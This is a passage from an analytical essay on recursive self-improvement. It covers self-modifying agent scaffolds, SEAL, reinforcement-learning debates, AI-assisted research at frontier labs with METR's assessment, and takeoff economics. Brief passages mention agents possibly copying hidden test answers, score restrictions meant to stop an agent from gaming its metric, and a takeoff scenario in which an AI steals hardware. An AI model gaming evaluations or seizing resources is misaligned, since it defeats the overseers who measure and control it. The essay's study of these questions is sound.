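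These scores probably overstate the system's ability somewhat, because the search program picked the winner using tasks from the same test. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench, o1's input also included the hidden tests for the tasks it was diagnosing. The researchers read through the logs and edits and found no sign that agents had copied the answers into their code.

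The final SWE-bench scaffold also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original scaffold. So replacing the weights added 9.5 points to the result of the two-week search without further searching. But the scaffold from the Polyglot run, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, added only about one point with either Claude model.

The full system's performance hadn't clearly levelled off after 80 steps, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving it. They do say the fixed model limits what the system can achieve. The system also couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing agents. *Hyperagents*, a follow-up from 2026, lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*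 (2026), describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

### A model that writes its own training text

SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) does change the weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model an encyclopedia passage and asked it to list things that follow from the passage. They call this list a self-edit. The training code then trained the model on the list, using a small set of add-on weights to save computation. The updated model answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

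This inner loop taught the model a passage. An outer loop repeated it with five different lists for each passage and trained the model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
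| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, but training on notes about it did. After two rounds of the outer loop, training on its own notes helped the model slightly more than training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds added little. By then the model had learned to break a passage into many simple facts, and there may not be much else to learn about taking notes.

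In another experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights had to solve ARC puzzles. It could choose how to rotate or flip the examples, how fast to train and for how long. It succeeded on 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% without any training on the puzzle. With settings chosen by people, it reached 100%. But there were only eight test puzzles, each attempted five times, and the researchers had picked ones they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

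SEAL also forgets. When Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. A program can usually gain a function without losing its old ones, but each fact in a network depends on many weights that other facts also use. The model didn't collapse completely, and the researchers hadn't built in any protection against forgetting, but a seed won't grow very far if it loses old knowledge whenever it gains some.

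The method is slow too, because testing one self-edit requires training and evaluating a whole model, which took 30 to 45 seconds even at this small size. It also needs questions with known answers for every passage. The model never changes the learning rule. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that rebuilds the scaffold. In practice, both SEAL and that follow-up let the model choose only training data and a few settings, and a fixed procedure turns those into new weights.

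### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

It's possible that this kind of practice teaches a model nothing new and only makes it more likely to use what it already knows. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. (Several of the researchers also worked on Absolute Zero, which came out a month later.) Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it has a chance q of solving a problem each time, then

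pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of whether it can solve them at all.

Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its reinforcement-trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The model became more reliable on some problems but stopped solving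 others that it had occasionally solved before.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems that it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. It's also nearly impossible to pass a full set of programming tests by guessing. The base model also gave a high probability to solutions that the trained model wrote. Unlike practice, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did let the base model solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

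Yue and colleagues don't claim this always holds. They used open models and fairly short training runs, and they suggest that more training, better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change the result. AlphaZero learned nearly everything it knew from reinforcement learning, so the method can create ability in a game. Language is harder to explore because there are far more possible sentences than legal moves, and a model will rarely sample a good solution if it gives that solution a very low probability.

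The dispute is still open. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if it uses a curriculum, a planned progression of practice problems. On the other side, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that describes self-improvement as sharpening a model towards answers it already favours. It adds that once a model has learned what it can from its own data, further training is like copying itself.

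If the sharpening view is right, the abilities were already in the weights, which would explain why a base model needs so little extra data and why the larger Qwen model gained more from the same practice. But such a seed couldn't grow beyond the abilities it had when pretraining ended. If curricula or longer training do add abilities, the model could keep gaining them for as long as somebody can supply problems and a reliable way to check the answers.

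### Weights as compiled code

A seed AI was supposed to understand its own program. In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong argued that large neural networks fit no part of that description. Training finds their inner workings by a kind of search, and nobody designs them. They aren't divided into modules that a programmer could replace one at a time. Even with good tools for studying networks, a model would struggle to find a flaw in its own weights and fix it the way a programmer fixes a bug.

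One reply was that this compares the wrong things. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which a processor can run but people can barely read. On this view, the weights are like the machine code, and the network's architecture, data and training procedure are like the source code. An AI could improve all of those without reading the weights. The original critic doubted that such improvements would help much.

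The analogy between weights and a compiled program is useful but imperfect. Each machine instruction has a defined effect, so an expert, or Yudkowsky's planned Aicore, could work out what a compiled program does. A single weight has no meaning on its own. Compiling is also quick and produces what the source code specifies, whereas training a large model can take months, and developers have to test the model to find out what it can do.

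Another commenter suggested that an AI might get good at predicting the effect of changes to weights, much as AI learned to predict how proteins fold, and could then add new abilities directly. The critic answered that you can't know which way to move the weights without doing the same computation that training does. Zweiger and colleagues mention early methods for editing weights directly, which try to locate and change the weights behind a particular fact, but correcting a fact is much more limited than adding a new way to reason.

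The weights are also too big for a model to read, unlike nanochat's code. Zweiger and colleagues say it is infeasible to show a model its own weights, since their larger model would have to read 7 billion numbers.

In all these experiments, much of the improvement comes from the weights, because they produce the practice problems, the edits and the notes. The weights are also most of the starting point, since the added code is short and the added computation is far less than pretraining requires. But the model never edits its weights directly. It either edits the scaffold and leaves the weights unchanged, or produces material that a fixed rule uses to change them. None of these systems trained a new base model. Zhang and colleagues would like their system to do so by rewriting its own training script, but they left this for later because it takes so much computation.

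## Is the seed the whole training pipeline?

Companies regularly train new base models, and they now use their existing models for much of the work. If anything today grows the way a seed AI was supposed to, it is this succession of models.

### One cycle

The cycle starts when people decide what the next model should do better. Engineers tell the current model what changes they want, and it writes most of the training code and checks it for bugs. Other copies of the model sort through web pages for the corpus, write extra training text, invent practice tasks and grade attempts at them. Researchers test these choices on small networks first, because a mistake in a full-size run is expensive, and models run many of those experiments too. Then the company uses thousands of chips for one large run, which can take months and produces the next model. That model takes over its predecessor's jobs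 in the next cycle.

At every step, something enters that the models didn't make:

| Step | What current models do | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | Suggest experiments | People's priorities and judgement |
| Writing training code | Write and review most of it | Engineers' goals and approval |
| Preparing the corpus | Grade, filter and rewrite text | Text that people wrote |
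| Building practice tasks | Invent problems and tests | Example tasks, documents, working software |
| Grading | Score attempts | Verified answers, people's ratings |
| Running small experiments | Launch, debug and compare them | Chips, power, a choice of what to measure |
| The large run | Help to diagnose faults | Far more chips and power |

DeepSeek did part of the data work this way for V3, using its other models to write many of the practice examples. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example of the engineering work. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken two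 or three days.

In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the results of small experiments add almost nothing to the code and corpus that the company already had, but the company still has to run the experiments to learn the results, just as AlphaZero had to play its games. Human text and human judgement, however, add information that no amount of computing inside the company would produce, as do measurements of the physical world, such as how fast a particular chip runs a piece of code.

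### Autoresearch, a cycle small enough to inspect

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, which runs part of this cycle on a single chip. It uses a simplified version of nanochat, whose code is short enough for an agent to read in full. Karpathy (2026) describes a loop that an AI agent can repeat all night:

1. The agent edits the training code.
2. The code trains a small model for five minutes.
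3. The agent checks whether the model got better.
4. It keeps the edit if so, discards it if not, and tries something else.

A model counts as "better" if it needs fewer bits per byte to predict text it hasn't trained on. The agent may change only one file, and the five-minute limit is in a different one, according to charleslow's published notes on the code. Without these restrictions, the easiest way to improve the score would be to train for longer or make the test easier.

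The time limit could also mislead the agent, because a change that helps a small network in its first five minutes might do nothing for a larger one that trains for hours. Karpathy therefore applied about 20 of the agent's changes to a larger model, which Fortune (2026) describes as still fairly small, and it trained 11% faster. That's a respectable gain on code he had already tuned by hand, but changing nanochat's corpus in the same month helped more, cutting the time to reach GPT-2's level by 27%. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried autoresearch on his company's data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments overnight. Both autoresearch results are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

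Karpathy introduces the code with a joke history from a future in which agents claim to be on the 10,205th generation of the program, which has become a "self-modifying binary" beyond human comprehension. That is fairly close to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 1999. But autoresearch isn't yet a closed loop, because the agent runs on a large commercial model, whose weights stay the same throughout, and improves the training of a tiny one. The tiny model gets better at predicting text but is far from able to edit its own training code.

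AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, did use Gemini models to slightly speed up the training of future Gemini models. The models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions go back to the models to be changed further. One of these programs decided how to break up large matrix multiplications so that they run efficiently on Google's chips. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made this operation 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

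The step from 23% to 1% is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a job takes a share f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. Making something 1.23 times faster saves about 19% of its time, so a total saving of 1% means that the operation had taken up only about 5% of the training run. The same rule applies to research. If writing code takes half of a project's time, a model that writes it instantly can at most double the speed of the project. Anthropic has run into this already, since its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and human review has become a bottleneck.

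### What the companies say about themselves

Most of the figures for full-size models come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. The 80% figure is also hard to use. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speed-up for engineers. For example, a model might write thousands of lines that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

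Anthropic also tests each new Claude model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small network run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these multiples aren't real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. On a similar task, Autoresearch achieved an 11% improvement when a good engineer had already worked on the code. The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models improved, but a company can't expect its next large training run to cost a fiftieth as much.

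An experiment from April 2026 involved more open-ended work. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between them in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which seriously limits its use for training a successor.

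Choosing what to do next is the part of research that people have delegated least to AI. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's did so 64% of the time, but the selection of moments favored the models. On 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

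In September 2026 Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The index grades research work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that none had reached AL5. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates. Around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform.

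Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to do the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that having AI evaluate AI-made work is risky. Even if the ratings are right, leading 26% of the work doesn't mean producing 26% of the progress, because the tasks a company hands over first are probably the easiest to specify.

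OpenAI made a similar claim that month, announcing that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

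### Has research as a whole sped up?

At least one outside test had less favorable results. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

This test doesn't rule out a large effect on the pipeline, because a model can fall short of an employee and still make researchers much faster. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such an effect, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from extra computing power. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic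 said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

By then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to examine the question inside Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main ones in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly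 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR was confident that the growth of training compute hadn't sped up enough to explain the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers other explanations. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR didn't think any of them could have kept it going for a year. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI. If the overall pace has doubled, that implies it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

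The public can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. A slow baseline would matter a good deal, since Anthropic's threshold compares the present with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much.

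METR also collected informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but it treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

Twelvefold productivity and a doubled pace can both be right, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress without faster growth in training compute would take a two- to threefold increase in the rate at which researchers find better methods. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

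rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. She raises the requirement to about tenfold because the easiest improvements are already gone. More labour here means every researcher working and thinking faster, which helps much more than adding the equivalent number of people.

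Other estimates of how productivity gains convert into faster progress differ widely. After a survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain, Anthropic argued that it would need roughly ten times that to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. A twelvefold gain would fall well short of doubling progress on Anthropic's old conversion, but would more than double it on Redwood's. So we can't tell from the polls how fast the pipeline is moving, and METR's estimate is better evidence because it starts from the models that came out.

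Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. It based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic's earlier view that it had seen no sustained doubling therefore no longer describes the company, but it's possible that no released model would justify the new view by itself.

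### Can a company be a seed?

Calling all this a seed seems to leave the word with very little meaning. The metaphor described something small that grows, and a company with several thousand employees and billions of dollars' worth of chips isn't small. Using a product to help make its successor is also common, as when a lorry manufacturer uses its lorries to deliver the parts for next year's lorries. And if a whole company counts as part of the seed, it's hard to see why the chip factories, power stations and writers of useful web pages it depends on shouldn't count too.

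The reply is that the pipeline is the smallest unit anyone has shown to produce a better successor, meaning a new base model that surpasses the models that helped to build it. Smaller systems have all relied on something bigger than what they produced. Autoresearch needed a large commercial model to improve a tiny one. Nanochat's corpus was chosen with help from a much larger model, and Absolute Zero and SEAL began with weights that Alibaba had already trained. I find this reply convincing, but only as a description of what people have tried so far. Nobody has published an experiment that removes parts of a leading company's pipeline one at a time to find out which are needed to produce the successor.

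A narrower definition of the seed would exclude chips and electricity. A plant's seed needs soil, water and sunlight, but the seed determines which plant grows, while the same soil can grow many different plants. Chips and electricity are more like soil, since one data centre could train either a Claude or a Gemini. The seed would then be the code, the current weights, the selected data, the practice tasks, the graders and the staff's knowledge. All of that except the staff's knowledge would fit on a few racks of disks.

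The staff's knowledge may be very valuable. In a reply to METR that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. He admits that companies also like to keep commercial secrets. But if he's right, a few pages about which methods work could save a competitor a lot of searching, and someone who copied only the weights wouldn't have that information.

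On this account, the starting point is that collection of files and know-how, together with enough chips and power to use it. Two processes then improve the system at different speeds. During a training run, the update rule changes millions or billions of weights at a time without understanding any of them. Between runs, people and the current model change the code, the corpus, the tasks and the graders. The system being improved therefore includes the training code, which stays fixed during a run but changes between models.

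Once a successor is finished, it becomes part of the system that improves the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has started to delay this step by waiting 14 days before it uses any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, with an exception for safety work.

With this switch, a better product makes the improver more capable, which Yudkowsky's definition of strong self-improvement requires and ordinary training lacks. But people are still a large part of the improver. The nearest match in Yudkowsky's list of epochs is the one in which the AI does a significant share of the labour while the programmers supply almost all the creative steps. An Anthropic employee described the work in the spring of 2026 in much the same way, saying that "humans have ideas" and the models implement, test and evaluate them.

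## Does dependence on data and compute rule out a fast takeoff?

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and a fast takeoff takes days to months. Yudkowsky imagined a program that could rewrite itself as soon as it thought of an improvement, but a new base model takes months of work and thousands of chips. If each step needs a large training run, takeoff could hardly happen in days. It might still take only a year or two, depending on how much each step speeds up the next.

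### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the most careful early argument for a fast takeoff. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power or find better algorithms, and either improves its thinking. Yudkowsky called the size of this effect the return on cognitive reinvestment. He explained it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942.

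When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi got k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when fragments of the split atoms break down. The other neutrons, which come out immediately, gave a k of only 0.9946 on their own. If they alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

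Yudkowsky sketched three scenarios for AI along the same lines:

- With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose the return on work is only its logarithm. A million units of work then buy about 13.8 units of improvement, and adding those to the next million raises the next return by about 0.00001.
- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already reinvests its gains. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
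- With prompt k well above 1, an AI improves itself many times in quick succession, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing much more hardware. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

He defended the last scenario, partly with evidence from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take evolution ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He called this version of the point incredibly oversimplified. People also invented farming, science and computers without being able to use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could improve itself in equivalent ways, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

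In deep learning, though, many of the gains are like delayed neutrons, because a better training method doesn't improve the current model until somebody pays for another run. Frontier runs have also been getting bigger, so each generation has cost more than the one before. And a self-improvement loop that needs some of the world's largest data centres is hard to hide and gives competitors time to catch up. This is a good objection to a takeoff in days, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's third scenario as he defined it, because a company that retrains on chips it already owns doesn't have to wait for a chip factory either.

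### An equation for the loop

Let A be the level of a company's software, measured so that doubling A halves the computing power needed for any given result. Let R be research effort. A simple equation for progress is

growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

The growth rate is proportional, as in "50% a year". The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If a is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and c sets the overall speed. The equation comes from the economics of innovation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) both build on versions of it.

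While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b)

Progress speeds up if a is greater than b and slows down if a is less than b. If a = 1 and b = 0.8, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.4. With b = 1.2, each doubling takes 15% more time, so the second takes about 13.8 months.

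| | b = 0.8 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

With b = 0.8, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. No real program can become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding before then. But even this "explosion" takes almost six years to produce a thousandfold gain, because the first doubling takes twelve months. If the first doubling took two months, the same gain would take just under a year.

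The starting speed therefore matters as much as the exponents. Davidson and Houlden treat the starting speed as a separate quantity in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, written for the research group Forethought. They also estimate how far software can improve before it reaches its effective limits, which determines when the acceleration has to stop.

The equation also helps explain why Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people pay too much attention to the threshold at k = 1. If a is greater than b by 0.02, each doubling takes 1.4% less time than the last, and if a is smaller by 0.02, each takes 1.4% more. It would take years to tell these two cases apart. Christiano argued in 2022 that AI development would be past the threshold well before takeoff, and that progress would be slow at first and accelerate gradually. He thinks the best guide to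 takeoff speed is how fast AI improves while people still do the research.

Christiano also asked why an AI should be so much better at AI research than at everything else. Yudkowsky's early answer was that he planned to give it a special sense for code. Language models have instead learned to program using much the same styles and tools as people, and they got good at it around the same time as they got good at other work. Christiano therefore expected AI to produce a small speedup in research before an enormous one.

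A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, the successor to the Singularity Institute, conceded that the two of them had probably conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds. He also thought self-improvement would be harder to start in a huge, opaque network than in a cleanly designed mind. But he still expected sudden jumps, because humans crossed some threshold that chimpanzees didn't. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which looks like the intermediate stage Christiano predicted. A jump could still come later, and a doubling at one company is little evidence for or against one.

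### When the chips are fixed

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the equation so far has left out the chips they use for this. Suppose, as Cotra did, that thinking and experiment compute, E, matter equally:

R = √(A × E)

If E is fixed, doubling A now raises research effort by only 41%. The exponent in the growth equation falls from a − b to a/2 − b, which is −0.3 when b = 0.8. Each doubling then takes 23% longer than the last, so growth slows in a scenario that would otherwise have led to an explosion.

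If thinking can't replace experiments at all, compute puts a hard limit on how much research effort is useful. Suppose a company has enough chips to use eight times its present research effort, and any effort beyond that is wasted. With b = 0.8, the first three doublings take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months, as before, but the next three take 11.3, 19.7 and 34.3 months. Progress would speed up for the first two and a half years, which would look like the start of an explosion, and then slow down.

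Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, then a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads companies to use 2% more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu show what each value means for an AI that can do all of a human researcher's work, given a fixed stock of chips:

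- If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that a is greater than b.
- If σ is exactly 1, a has to be multiplied by the weight of thinking in research, as in the square-root example.
- If σ is below 1, the chips cap research effort. An explosion then requires b to be negative, which means that ideas get *easier* to find.

They consider a negative b fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

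The estimate of σ used data on wages, headcounts, chip prices and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covered one company in one year. As computing got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, so thinking and computing looked like good substitutes.

Then they changed one assumption and counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw computing power, because a lab that trains bigger models probably needs bigger experiments too. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that more thinking can't make up for having fewer experiments.

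The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

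In practice, the compute limit depends partly on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can learn from runs a thousandth of the frontier size, they can do a thousand times as many on the same chips. As long as the ratio of experiment size to frontier size stays the same, it doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But an AI that kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs would loosen the compute limit as it improved. Autoresearch already relies on extrapolating from small runs.

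Training compute may be a tighter limit than experiment compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained historical network designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6, or 9% a year, for improvements that help equally at any scale.

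If future improvements are like this, an AI with a fixed number of chips could make brilliant discoveries that it can't use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T, the training compute, is 100, capability rises with A until it reaches 10,000, and then further improvements to A add nothing until somebody buys more chips. But they also suggest that Gundlach's result may reflect researchers' incentives. Companies have increased their computing power every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that help at the next scale up and little reason to look for any others. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for other kinds of methods, and nobody knows how much they would find.

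### Waiting for the next model

A minimum retraining time slows the loop less than a shortage of chips does. Suppose each new model doubles A and takes at least three months to train. With b = 0.8, the first ten doublings take longer than three months anyway, so the minimum doesn't delay the first thousandfold gain. After that, the minimum turns an explosion into steady exponential growth, but A still doubles every three months, or grows sixteenfold a year.

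Even this limit assumes that each run gives one doubling. The current model can keep looking for improvements while its successor trains, and if the next run includes everything it finds, the number of doublings per run keeps rising. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, that number eventually rises by about 25% from each run to the next. Growth then continues to accelerate, although it can no longer become infinite in a finite time.

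Training is only part of the delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the delay from when a model's abilities improve to when that improvement makes research more productive, which includes testing and deployment. But some gains need no new training run. A faster program for running the existing model, or a better scaffold, gives the company more AI labour the same day. These gains are like the prompt neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which are released almost immediately. On their own they would probably run out fairly soon, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

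### Better code or better data?

A, as defined here, includes any change that reduces the computing needed for a given result. A cleaner corpus therefore counts as better software, even if the training code stays the same. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Consistent with this, nanochat gained more from a new corpus than from an AI agent's edits to its code.

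The distinction matters because an AI can rewrite code by itself but can't always produce better data. Suppose code and data contribute equally:

A = √(code × data)

If the data stop improving, the code has to get four times better to double A. The exponent in the growth equation becomes a − 2b, which is −0.6 for b = 0.8, so each doubling of A takes 52% longer than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a case less favorable to a fast takeoff, in which training has two necessary parts and AI speeds up only one of them. Amdahl's law then limits the total gain. They call the result a growth spurt, which looks like an explosion until the part that AI doesn't speed up accounts for nearly all the cost of training.

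How soon the data run out depends on the kind of data. Filtering web pages gives a large gain, but mostly only once, because the same rubbish can't be removed again. Practice tasks are easier to multiply, at least where a program can check the answers, and AI can help build them. Records of clinical trials, factory work or court cases accumulate only as fast as people carry out that work. Better code can make up for some of the shortage, but Kim and Kotha's method does this by using far more compute, so a company short of both data and chips couldn't rely on it.

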